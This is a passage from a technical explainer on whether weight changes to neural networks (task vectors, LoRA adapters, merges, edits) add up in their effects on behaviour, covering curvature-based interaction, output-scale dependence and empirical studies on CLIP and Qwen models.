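# The additivity assumption in weight-space methods for editing and auditing models

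## What does it mean for changes to a model's weights to add up?

The additivity assumption is that making two changes to a neural network's weights produces the effects on its behaviour that each change would have alone. Several families of machine learning methods rely on it to combine specialised models, correct factual errors, remove unwanted abilities and split a network into parts small enough to study. These methods all treat the weights as a sum, which is always possible because weights are numbers. But the effects on behaviour may not add up, because a neural network is a nonlinear function of its weights. How often they do is an empirical question, and it matters for safety when the ability someone hopes to subtract is dangerous.

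### Weights, fine-tuning and task vectors

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing it through a stack of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The entries of these matrices are the weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights in a direction that reduces the error (the "loss") on a set of examples. A large language model has billions of weights, which can be written as a single vector.

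A language model's raw output is a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1 while the others stay fixed multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7.

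Fine-tuning means training an already trained network, called the base model, further on a narrower set of examples. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) defined a task vector as the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights, entry by entry. Adding the task vector back to the base model recovers the fine-tuned model exactly, and adding half of it gives a model whose weights are halfway between the two. Subtracting it moves the base model's weights in the opposite direction, to values that the fine-tuning run never reached. Ilharco and colleagues found that adding two task vectors often gave one model that was good at both tasks, and that subtracting one made a model worse at its task with little change on other tasks.

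Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and compute, so many people train a low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter instead, which freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and learns an update to it. In the notation of *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the update is (α/r)BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, while the full matrix holds 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins at the base model. Multiplying out the updates gives an ordinary task vector that is zero on every matrix the adapter did not adapt.

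Adding two adapters means adding their products, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Adding the thin matrices first and then multiplying gives (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which contains two extra terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, that belong to neither adapter.

### Three claims that get run together

Changes to a model's weights can always be added together, provided the networks have the same architecture. Adding two changes, u and v, to the base weights gives a valid setting of the weights even if u and v are random noise. No experiment could refute this, and it implies nothing about how the resulting model behaves.

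The effect of a weight change is the network's output with the change minus its output without it. Two changes are additive, for a given input and a given way of measuring the output, if the effect of making both equals the sum of their separate effects.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) uses the term "weight disentanglement" for a stricter condition, in which each task vector changes a network's outputs only on inputs from its own task. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes this as a locality property. If a network has it, a merge of a traffic-sign model and a satellite-photo model produces the same output for a traffic sign as the traffic-sign model alone.

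Disentanglement implies additivity because at most one of the changes has an effect on any one input. The reverse does not hold. Two changes can both raise the same logit on the same input and have their effects sum exactly, which is additive but not disentangled. Sometimes people want both changes to affect the same input. Crisostomi mentions merging a model that can code with one that speaks Japanese to get a model that codes in Japanese. Both changes have to act at once on a request for code in Japanese, so an engineer who wants that result would not want disentanglement on that request.

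Disentanglement also does not make a network linear. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out that a task vector's effect on inputs from its own task may depend on the weights in any way. Adding half of a task vector could still produce only a tenth of the full effect.

### Interaction, with two small examples

The gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is the interaction. Written out and simplified, it is

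f(base + u + v) − f(base + u) − f(base + v) + f(base)

where f is whatever one reads off the network for a given input. Computing it takes four models: the base, the base with each change alone, and the base with both. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, takes this four-way difference at every layer of a merged language model, with f as the layer's internal state. Statisticians have used the same expression for a long time. In a clinical trial of two treatments, as Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, set it out, the four models become four groups of patients, who receive both drugs, one of them, or neither.

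Suppose a network has just two weights, a and b, and its output is a times b. Both weights start at 1, so the output is 1. Raising either weight alone by 1 increases the output to 2, an effect of +1. If these effects added up, raising both weights would give an output of 3. The actual output is 2 × 2 = 4, so the interaction between the two changes is 4 − 3 = 1.

The example describes a two-layer network that takes the number 1 as input and multiplies it by a single weight in each layer. Deep networks contain many such products, since a change to an early layer alters the numbers that a later layer multiplies. By itself, each change has an effect proportional to its size. Raising a by 2, for instance, has twice the effect of raising it by 1, and lowering it by 1 has the opposite effect. An engineer who tested each edit alone, at a dozen different sizes, would see two straight lines and no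 sign that the effects fail to add up when the edits are combined.

A change's effect can fail to scale or reverse with the change even when there is no second change for it to interact with. This is single-change nonlinearity. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its output is max(0, w), which is the ReLU, a standard nonlinear function in neural networks. Starting from w = 0, adding 1 to the weight raises the output to 1, but subtracting 1 leaves the output at 0 instead of lowering it to −1. Testing the addition, however carefully, would not show what the subtraction does.

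Either failure can occur without the other. The product shows interaction between two changes that are each linear. In max(0, w₁) + max(0, w₂), both changes are nonlinear but they don't interact. It is easy to measure the two failures together by mistake, for instance by comparing a merged model with a straight-line extrapolation from the base. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026) avoids this by running each task vector alone at a range of strengths and building the additive prediction from the observed outputs, so that only the interaction is left over. The distinction is less clear when u and v point the same way. If the output is w² and w starts at 0, adding 1 twice gives an interaction of 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, all of which comes from curvature along a single direction.

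For smooth functions in general, curvature explains the interaction. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) study the same four-term difference for changes to a network's internal activations. They prove that its size is at most the product of the sizes of the two changes and the greatest curvature in the region between the four runs. The same argument applies to weights, so shrinking both changes shrinks the interaction faster than it shrinks the effects. With steps of 0.1 in the product example, each separate effect is 0.1 and the interaction is 0.01, about 5 per cent of the joint effect, compared with a third for steps of 1. Small changes therefore tend to look additive whether or not large ones are, so a test on small changes is weak evidence about large ones.

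Changes can also interact in groups of three or more. If the output is a × b × c and all three weights start at 0, raising any one or two of them by 1 leaves the output at 0, but raising all three makes it 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the joint effect of many changes is the sum of their separate effects plus one interaction term for every group of two or more. Eight changes have 247 interaction terms, of which only 28 are for pairs.

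The formula is also hard to compute accurately. It subtracts numbers that are often nearly equal, so rounding error can be much larger than their true difference. When Zhu estimated how much interaction each layer creates at the low numerical precision common in training, 75 to 90 per cent of the result was rounding error.

### The answer depends on the output scale

So far f has just been a number. For a real model, we have to choose which quantity f measures, and that choice can determine whether the changes add up. For a question with two possible answers, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one is the log-odds of answering correctly. Suppose the base model's log-odds are −3, and each of two weight changes adds exactly 2.

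| Scale | Base | u alone | v alone | Both | Additive prediction | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.49 | +0.24 |
| Correct (1) or not (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The same four models are additive on the log-odds scale, but in probability the two changes seem to reinforce each other, and in accuracy an ability seems to appear only when both are applied. If the base model starts at +1 instead, the probability interaction changes sign, to −0.18, because probabilities can rise only slightly once they are near 1. The accuracy interaction is then zero, since all four models get the question right. The interaction in the product example also depends on the scale. It vanishes on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding.

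Walter and Belo state the general rule for trials that the absence of interaction on one scale implies its presence on another, which holds whenever both treatments have an effect. In genetics, *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) tested whether genetic effects on height differ between the sexes, using data from about 300,000 people in the UK Biobank. The interaction was highly significant in centimetres (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹) but not significant on a log scale (p = 0.09). The interaction in centimetres seems to have arisen only because men are taller, so a variant that makes people 1 per cent taller adds more centimetres to men.

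Some interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps outputs in the same order. Suppose the change u raises the output when made alone but lowers it once v is in place. Every such rescaling preserves the direction of both effects, so they can never be equal and the interaction can never be zero. Costantino and colleagues use this kind of sign reversal as their basic example of an interaction that does not depend on scale. It is worth looking for in networks too, because switching to another metric that keeps outputs in the same order cannot remove it.

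For language models, Zhu and colleagues compute their additive prediction by adding the logits of the two single-change models, subtracting the base model's logits, and then applying softmax. Each token's predicted probability is therefore proportional to its probability under one change times its probability under the other, divided by its probability under the base model. This is a sensible choice because it can never predict a probability above 1. They call it "a chosen operationalization of additivity" and acknowledge that others are possible.

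They also applied the four-term formula to pass@1, the share of programming problems that a model solves at the first attempt. They compared two merges, code with safety and code with maths. The code-and-safety merge showed clearly more interaction in the models' output distributions on plain code prompts. In pass@1 on one benchmark, the difference in interaction was 4.1 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.4 to 12.6. That interval includes both zero and large differences, so the benchmark result is poor evidence either way. An engineer who looked only at the benchmark could still conclude that the two merges had equally little interaction.

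### What each method needs to be true

Task arithmetic, which adds and subtracts task vectors, requires each vector to keep its effect when combined with others and, when subtracted, to reverse that effect on its own task without affecting other tasks. Merging combines whole fine-tuned models into one. According to Song and Zheng's survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), the models must share a base, the loss must stay low along a straight path between their weights, and their changes must not conflict. Parameter decomposition splits a trained network's weights into a sum of parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) requires that the parts not used on a given input can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. Whether real networks can be decomposed this way is "ultimately an empirical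 question", according to *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which described an earlier version of the approach. Factual editing, which changes some weights to replace one stored fact, requires many successive edits to accumulate without interfering with one another or altering other facts. Unlearning by subtraction requires that subtracting the weight change that taught an ability removes that ability and little else, and that the ability does not return when the weights are changed again.

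## Why can added weight changes work in a nonlinear network?

In 2022 Ilharco and colleagues found that adding whole fine-tuned models often works, though there is little reason to expect this in a network full of products and ReLUs. Their main test used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, which classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. They fine-tuned separate copies on eight datasets, including car models, satellite photos, traffic signs and handwritten digits. They then summed the eight task vectors, multiplied the sum by one coefficient chosen on held-out data, and added the result to the base model.

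Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the test on three sizes of CLIP. In the smallest, average accuracy on the eight tasks rose from 48.4 per cent for the base model to 71.4 per cent for the merged one, and in the largest it rose from 64.4 to 85.1 per cent. Normalised accuracy divides the merged model's accuracy on each task by that of the model fine-tuned on that task alone. By this measure, the smallest merged model kept 76.5 per cent of the fine-tuned models' accuracy and the largest kept 88.8 per cent, with one set of weights instead of eight. Ilharco and colleagues also found that when four tasks were related as "A is to B as C is to D", combining the task vectors from three of them could improve accuracy on the fourth without any training data from it.

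### Interaction as curvature

Take one input and one output, such as a logit, and treat that output as a function f of the weights. Near the base weights θ₀, a small change u gives

f(θ₀ + u) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f·u + ½uᵀHu.

The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output rises with each weight. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, and its entry Hᵢⱼ measures how much a change in weight j alters the output's sensitivity to weight i. The term ½uᵀHu is single-change nonlinearity, since it keeps its sign when u reverses. When the outputs of all four models in the interaction formula are expanded this way, the base output, the gradient terms and both single-change terms cancel, leaving only uᵀHv.

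An exact version lets H vary with the weights. Let s and t run from 0 to 1 and set how much of u and of v the network receives. Integrating the mixed second derivative over both gives

interaction = ∫₀¹∫₀¹ uᵀH(θ₀ + su + tv)v ds dt,

which is the average of uᵀHv over the rectangle (strictly, a parallelogram) with the four models at its corners. The formula holds for smooth networks, and kinks such as those in ReLU add further terms. In the network that multiplies its two weights, H has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere. There uᵀHv equals 1 across the whole rectangle, which matches the interaction of 1 that came from subtracting the four outputs.

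uᵀHv is the sum of uᵢHᵢⱼvⱼ over all pairs of weights. A pair contributes only if u changes the first weight, v changes the second, and changing one weight alters the effect of changing the other. The sum is therefore small if the changes are small, or if they act through separate features, as in max(0, w₁) + max(0, w₂), where H₁₂ is zero. It can also be small because positive and negative terms cancel, but this is more fragile. H also depends on the input, so two changes may interact on a traffic sign but not on a satellite photo.

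Since interaction shrinks faster than the separate effects do, it helps to scale task vectors down before adding them.

Song and Zheng write that adding task vectors assumes they lie in roughly perpendicular subspaces, but perpendicularity alone is not enough. In the product network, the changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are exactly perpendicular, yet they interact. For the changes to add, uᵀHv must be zero, which depends on the network as well as the changes, whereas perpendicularity (uᵀv = 0) depends only on the changes.

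### The formal definition of weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define weight disentanglement for tasks whose inputs do not overlap. Write Dₜ for the set of inputs belonging to task t, τₜ for its task vector and αₜ for the coefficient on that vector. A network is disentangled if, over some range of coefficients, its output splits as

f(x; θ₀ + Σαₜτₜ) = g₀(x) + Σgₜ(x; αₜτₜ),

where gₜ is zero for every input outside Dₜ, and g₀ is zero for every input that belongs to any of the tasks.

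This rules out interaction. Let u and v be the task vectors of tasks 1 and 2, and let the coefficients include 0 and 1. For any input from task 1,

f(θ₀ + u + v) = f(θ₀ + u) and f(θ₀ + v) = f(θ₀),
so f(θ₀ + u + v) − f(θ₀ + u) − f(θ₀ + v) + f(θ₀) = 0.

The same argument works for task 2, and on inputs from neither task all four outputs are equal.

Exact linearity in the weights also rules out interaction, because H is then zero, but it does not imply disentanglement. Suppose the output is θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed list of features of the input. Any two weight changes then add exactly, but v still shifts the output on task 1's inputs by v·φ(x), which is zero only when v is perpendicular to those features. If a satellite-photo task vector raises the logit of the wrong traffic sign by 3, adding it to the traffic-sign model raises that logit by the full 3, which can make the merged model misclassify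 the sign.

### Does fine-tuning stay in the linear range?

One early explanation, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues credit to Wortsman and colleagues, was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that curvature is negligible and the network's output is approximately the base output plus ∇f·u, where u is the weight change. If so, adding weight changes would add their effects on the output.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues took task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning and applied them to a linear approximation of the network instead of the network itself. Accuracy on single tasks fell sharply at all three model sizes, so ordinary fine-tuning moves CLIP's weights outside the region where the approximation is accurate. They then merged the linearised models to see whether merging might use only the linear part, even if single tasks need more. They also tried fine-tuning in the tangent space,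 which trains the linear approximation itself so that the resulting task vectors suit it.

| Method | Smallest CLIP: merged accuracy (%) | Smallest: normalised (%) | Largest CLIP: merged accuracy (%) | Largest: normalised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4 | – | 64.4 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 76.5 | 85.1 | 88.8 |
| Ordinary task vectors in the linearised network | 57.1 | 81.9 | 75.2 | 90.0 |
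| Fine-tuning in the tangent space | 76.5 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 93.5 |

Models linearised after fine-tuning kept a larger share of their single-task accuracy when merged than ordinary models did. But their single-task accuracy was much lower, so their merged accuracy was also lower, by 14 points in the smallest model and 10 points in the largest. Tangent-space fine-tuning recovered most of the lost single-task accuracy and did best on both the share kept and merged accuracy.

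The linear rows also isolate the loss that isn't caused by interaction between task vectors, which is hard to do elsewhere. Task vectors can't interact in a linearised network, but the smallest one still lost 15 to 18 per cent of its specialists' accuracy after merging. That loss must come from task vectors shifting outputs on one another's inputs, or from the coefficient, which makes each vector weaker than it was after training.

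Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured disentanglement more directly with what they call the disentanglement error. For two tasks, this is the share of task 1's inputs on which adding τ₂ to a model that already has τ₁ changes the predicted class, plus the equivalent share for task 2. They computed it over a grid of coefficients for several pairs of tasks. The error was close to zero around the base model and rose once both coefficients passed 1. The low-error region was larger for linearised networks. As a test of additivity, the measure misses shifts too small to change the predicted class, and it includes class changes that τ₂ causes on task 1's inputs even when the effects of τ₁ and τ₂ add exactly.

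Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024) report in *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* that tangent-space training takes two to three times the compute of ordinary fine-tuning and produces less accurate specialists. They describe a merged model's accuracy as the specialists' accuracy minus a gap, and linearisation shrinks that gap by weakening the specialists. They instead fine-tune only the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the input. Linearising these models after training changed their accuracy less than linearising fully fine-tuned models did, which suggests that the attention layers stay closer to the linear range.

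In Jin and colleagues' runs, this method gave the smallest CLIP model a merged accuracy of 78.4 per cent, against 76.3 for tangent-space training and 70.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. For Flan-T5, a Google language model, the merged accuracies they list for the method on seven language tasks average 85.3 per cent, against 77.8 for tangent-space training and 73.2 for ordinary fine-tuning.

The reasoning behind the method is weaker than the results. Jin and colleagues state that task vectors are disentangled if fine-tuning stays in the linear range, but the θ·φ(x) example shows that this does not follow. Near-linearity can remove the interaction between task vectors, but something else has to confine each vector's effect to its own task's inputs.

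### What pre-training contributes

The property that lets added weight changes work appears to come from pre-training, the long first phase of training on broad data. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition test starting from random weights. The smallest model still learned the individual tasks to some extent, averaging 48.5 per cent accuracy, but the merged model scored 5.5 per cent, about the same as an untrained network. Tangent-space fine-tuning from random weights reached 27.8 per cent on single tasks and 3.8 per cent after merging. This second result is more informative because those networks were exactly additive, yet their accuracy still collapsed after merging.

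The linear case also shows that pre-training has to supply gradients that keep training on one task from changing the outputs on another. After tangent-space fine-tuning, the change in output on a new image x is a weighted sum of the products ∇f(xₙ)·∇f(x), one for each training image xₙ. Training on aerial photos therefore leaves the output on a car photo unchanged if the car photo's gradient is perpendicular to the aerial photos' gradients, or if the weighted products happen to cancel. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues analysed a CLIP model trained on aerial scenes and found that the patterns it used to represent the aerial task were much stronger on aerial photos than on photos of cars.

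Weight disentanglement may not depend on learning from captions, as CLIP did. In *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024) tested image models that have no text encoder and so need a separate output layer for each task. They first trained that layer with the rest of the network frozen (linear probing). They then froze the layer, fine-tuned the rest of the network and merged only the fine-tuned part. Disentanglement error was low around the pre-trained weights for every kind of pre-training they tried, and they conclude that disentanglement is a general consequence of pre-training.

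Their merged accuracies give less cause for optimism. The best coefficients ranged from 0 to 0.15, so the merged networks had barely moved from the base:

- A model pre-trained on labelled images from the large ImageNet-21k collection reached 81.7 per cent. Linear probing alone gave 80.7, and the specialists averaged 91.7.
- CLIP's image encoder, with the same kind of output layers, gained more, from 86.3 to 89.8 per cent.
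- For a model pre-trained without labels by a method called DINO, the best coefficient was zero, which amounts to not merging at all, even though fine-tuning had improved the specialists by 8 points.

Any network has a low disentanglement error close enough to its base weights, because a tiny weight change flips few predictions. This matters only if the low-error region extends far enough for the task vectors to do something useful there. For most of the models that Hazimeh and colleagues tested, the region seems not to have extended very far.

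### Separate features for separate tasks

In a linearised network, disentanglement is an orthogonality condition. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding task j's weight change τⱼ leaves task t's outputs unchanged exactly when τⱼ·∇f(x) = 0 for every input x of task t. The paper proposes task-feature specialisation as a reason this product might be zero. Each column of a weight matrix produces one internal feature, and a network is specialised for two tasks if no feature affects the output on both.

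The proof considers each column separately. If task t does not use a feature, the gradient for that feature's column is zero on task t's inputs. If task j does not use the feature, training on task j does not change the column, so that part of τⱼ is zero. When the tasks share no features, at least one of these two factors is zero in every column, so the whole product is zero.

The theorem needs two strong assumptions. The first is the linear approximation, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had already found to be inaccurate for CLIP. That approximation alone removes interaction, so the theorem explains only locality. The second is the specialisation, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge rarely holds in practice because different tasks can rely on the same features. They also cite an analysis by Hongkang Li and colleagues that covers nonlinear transformers and relates success to how the tasks'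 data correlate.

With some further assumptions, specialisation also makes columns that serve different tasks perpendicular. Liu and colleagues measured the angles between columns in a pre-trained CLIP model and found a sharp peak at 90 degrees, which they treat as a clue that the model is specialised. The clue is weak because random directions in high-dimensional spaces are also nearly perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, the angle between two random directions is typically within about two degrees of 90. An untrained network would show a similar peak, even though untrained networks cannot be merged this way.

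Their practical proposal, OrthoReg, does not require the base model to be specialised. It adds a penalty of ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖² to the fine-tuning loss for each layer, where ΔW is the layer's weight change and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the columns of ΔW are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. It uses no information about other tasks. The proof that this makes different tasks' vectors perpendicular to each other treats their weight changes as independent random draws and assumes that the gradients for a task's individual inputs point in much the same direction as its task vector. Fine-tuning runs that share a base model and overlapping features may satisfy neither assumption, but the task vectors did become more nearly perpendicular in the experiments.

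When added to ordinary fine-tuning, OrthoReg also raised accuracy after merging, from 70.3 to 73.4 per cent in the smallest model and from 84.1 to 88.2 per cent in the largest. Normalised accuracy rose far more in the smallest model, from 77.6 to 93.9 per cent, and reached 100.1 per cent in the largest. Liu and colleagues interpret the last figure as a sign of almost no interference between tasks.

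But normalised accuracy also rises when the specialists get worse. Dividing merged accuracy by normalised accuracy gives a rough estimate of the specialists' own accuracy, and suggests that it fell from about 91 to about 78 per cent in the smallest model. The 3-point gain in merged accuracy is useful, but most of the 16-point gain in normalised accuracy seems to come from weaker specialists. Jin and colleagues describe the same trade-off for linearisation.

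### Task vectors as gradient steps

Another explanation comes from how training produces a task vector. Crisostomi interprets task vectors as approximate gradients. The clearest case is a single epoch (one pass through the data) of gradient descent where each step uses the whole dataset. The epoch is then one step, and the task vector is exactly −η∇Lₜ(θ₀), where Lₜ is the loss on task t, η is the learning rate, and θ₀ is the starting weights. Because gradients of different losses add, adding the task vectors from several one-step runs to θ₀ gives the same weights as one step of training on all the tasks together.

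The match fails at the second step, because by then each separate run has moved only along its own gradient, while joint training has moved along all of them. To leading order, the weights after two steps differ by η² times the sum of Hₜ∇Lₛ over all pairs of different tasks t and s, where Hₜ is now the Hessian of task t's loss. The difference again comes from curvature linking the two tasks. This fits the observation that task arithmetic works better with small learning rates and short training runs. Fine-tuning usually uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. Rescaled gradients do not add, so with Adam the match can fail at the first step.

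Summing one-step task vectors gives the same weights as one step of joint training, even if the network's outputs are far from additive. That single step may not be enough to learn the tasks. The gradient view can therefore explain why a merged model resembles a jointly trained one, but it does not imply that we can predict the merged model's outputs from those of the individual fine-tuned models.

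### Cross-task linearity

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked at the features inside each layer. They took two models fine-tuned from the same base on different tasks, averaged their weights, and compared the features of the averaged model with the average of the two models' features. The features pointed in nearly the same direction and had nearly the same length. This held in small image networks, vision transformers and T5, a text model. They call the property cross-task linearity:

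f⁽ˡ⁾(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≈ αf⁽ˡ⁾(θ₁) + (1 − α)f⁽ˡ⁾(θ₂)

for every layer l and every α between 0 and 1, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two fine-tuned models.

Later layers could also use averaged features. Zhou and colleagues fed features from the ninth block of two edited vision transformers into the remaining layers of the base model. The combined network could do both tasks with the average of the two sets of features, but only one with either set alone.

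Cross-task linearity is not quite additivity. Applied to two task vectors, it gives

f(θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂)) ≈ ½f(θ₀ + 2λτ₁) + ½f(θ₀ + 2λτ₂),

which compares the merge with each task vector at double strength. To get additivity, one also needs linearity between the base and each doubled model, so that doubling a task vector doubles its effect. A mismatch in this test could therefore come from interaction or from single-change nonlinearity.

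Zhou and colleagues prove two results about cross-task linearity. The first is that if the property holds between every pair of edited models, the output splits approximately into a sum of parts, each involving one task vector. The proof relies on a conjecture that if the property holds between models A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. They present the result as a link to weight disentanglement, but the theorem establishes only additivity, not locality, because nothing in it requires each part to vanish outside its own task's inputs.

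Their second theorem bounds the error. For a single output, the gap between the averaged model and the average of the models is at most

½α(1 − α)λ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

plus third-order terms, where λ bounds the size of the Hessian at the base. The two-weight product network meets this bound exactly. Halfway between weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) the output is 2.25, the average of the two outputs is 2, and the formula gives 0.25. In large networks the bound is likely to be loose, because it uses the strongest curvature in any direction and gives no credit for tasks that act through separate features.

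These findings seem to conflict with the evidence that CLIP's fine-tuning is not linear. Zhou and colleagues answer that they claim only approximate linearity in the real networks, whereas the earlier test replaced each network with its tangent at the base. Their use of cosine similarity may also explain part of the difference. It compares whole feature vectors, which come largely from the base model, so an error that is small compared with the features can be large compared with the change that fine-tuning made. As a check, they show that the averaged model's features are more similar to the average of the two fine-tuned models' features than those two models' features are to each other. This helps, but it does not measure the error as a share of the change.

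Zhou and colleagues also used small image networks to investigate what produces the property. Longer pre-training strengthened it, as did using fine-tuning data more like the pre-training data. The length of fine-tuning and the similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference. The researchers left a thorough study of large language models to future work, and Zhu and colleagues have since measured interaction in such models directly.

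## How far do two task vectors depart from additivity?

The interaction between two task vectors depends on the prompt as well as on the tasks. In one merge that Zhu and colleagues measured, the interaction was ten times as large on some kinds of prompt as on others. Their experiments, on language models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, are the most direct test so far of whether the effects of two task vectors add.

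### Measuring interaction over a grid

Each measurement starts from a base model θ₀ and two task vectors, u and v, which come from LoRA adapters in most of the experiments. Zhu and colleagues build models with weights θ₀ + αu + βv, where α and β each take seven values from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2. That makes 49 models, and the one with α = β = 1 is the ordinary merge. Thirteen of them have at least one coefficient equal to zero, so each is either the base model alone or the base model plus one task vector at one of six strengths. The logits of those 13 models give an additive prediction for each of the other 36.

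Suppose only two tokens are possible. The base model gives the first one a probability of 0.5, and each task vector alone raises this to 0.8, which multiplies the odds by 4, from 1 to 4. If the two effects add in logits, the merged model's odds should be 4 × 4 = 16, which is a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94.

Zhu and colleagues compare the prediction with the merged model's actual output using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions p and q:

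JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2.

The sums run over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and at most ln 2, about 0.69. On its own it is hard to interpret, because a merge that barely changes the base model cannot end up far from the prediction either. The interaction ratio therefore divides it by the distance the merge has moved:

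R = mean JSD(merged, predicted) / mean JSD(merged, base).

Each mean covers all the prompts and all 36 grid points, and the ratio is computed from the two means. Computing a separate ratio for each prompt would give enormous values for a few prompts on which the merge has almost no effect.

In the two-token example, the ratio is about 3 per cent if the merged model gives the first token a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.94, about 9 per cent at 0.87, and 46 per cent at 0.80. At 0.87, the log-odds have risen by only 1.9 instead of the predicted 2.8, a shortfall of nearly a third. The ratio understates the shortfall because, for small differences, the divergence grows with the square of the gap.

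Small changes tend to look additive, so Zhu and colleagues rescale every task vector to the median length before merging. No training run produced the rescaled vectors, but the results on code and instruction prompts were similar without rescaling.

### Which pairs interact, and on which prompts

The main experiments use Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. Zhu and colleagues trained adapters on maths problems, programming, general instructions and safety (responses to potentially harmful requests), with 3,000 examples per task and three random seeds. They measured the ratio on 60 held-out prompts of each kind, using only the probabilities of the first token of the response.

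They mainly compare a code+safety merge with a code+maths merge. For a given seed, both merges contain the same code adapter, so any difference between the merges must come from the other adapter. The table gives the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its last two columns give the code+safety figure divided by the code+maths figure, for the ratio's numerator and denominator separately.

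| Prompts | Code+maths ratio (%) | Code+safety ratio (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) | Interaction, relative size | Distance from base, relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 2.9 | 3.0 | +0.1 (−0.8 to 0.9) | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Code | 2.5 | 8.5 | +6.0 (4.1 to 7.9) | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Instructions | 1.7 | 9.3 | +7.6 (5.6 to 9.7) | 15 | 2.8 |
| Safety | 4.2 | 6.2 | +2.0 (0.0 to 4.1) | 9.8 | 6.6 |

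As a share of the total movement from the base model, interaction is about 6 points higher for the code+safety merge on code prompts and no different on maths prompts. On maths prompts, the code+safety merge has 2.4 times as much interaction in absolute terms, but it also moves 2.3 times as far from the base model, so the shares are equal. It is also correct to say, based on the raw divergences, that code and safety interact more on every kind of prompt, but this describes the absolute amount of interaction rather than its share.

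The difference on code and instruction prompts appeared in every model Zhu and colleagues tried. On code prompts it was 6.2 points in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 9.5 points in the 7-billion one and 4.9 points in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning all the weights of the smallest model still gave a difference of 4.4 points, so low-rank adapters are not the cause. The 7-billion model also had a difference of 2.0 points on maths prompts.

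The finding of no difference on maths prompts also depends on looking only at the first token, and probably doesn't hold for the rest of the answer. In a further test on public maths and programming problems, Zhu and colleagues fed the models reference answers and measured the ratio across the whole answer. The difference was 3.7 points on code and 1.9 on maths, with an interval for maths of 0.9 to 2.9.

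For comparison, the researchers merged code vectors with random vectors of the same length and with code vectors from different seeds. The random vectors gave ratios between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent on every kind of prompt, and about 0.4 per cent on code. Merging two code vectors gave 9.3 per cent on code prompts, more than code+safety, although the researchers had predicted almost no interaction. Part of that figure may be curvature along a shared direction, as in the w² example, because merging two versions of the same skill amounts to applying it at double strength.

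Zhu and colleagues arrange the four results for code prompts (0.4, 2.5, 8.5 and 9.3 per cent) as a scale of how closely related two tasks are. The ends of the scale make sense, but the middle is doubtful because most people would say that programming has more in common with maths than with safety, and the study has no separate measure of relatedness to contradict this.

### Predicting the order in advance

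A pattern found in four tasks might not extend to others, so Zhu and colleagues wrote down predictions for two new tasks, summarising news articles and translating English into French, before training adapters for them. They expected high interaction when either new task was merged with safety or instructions, and low interaction when it was merged with maths. Comparing each of the four "high" pairs with each of the two "low" pairs gives eight comparisons, and they would count the test as a success if the high pair showed more interaction in at least six.

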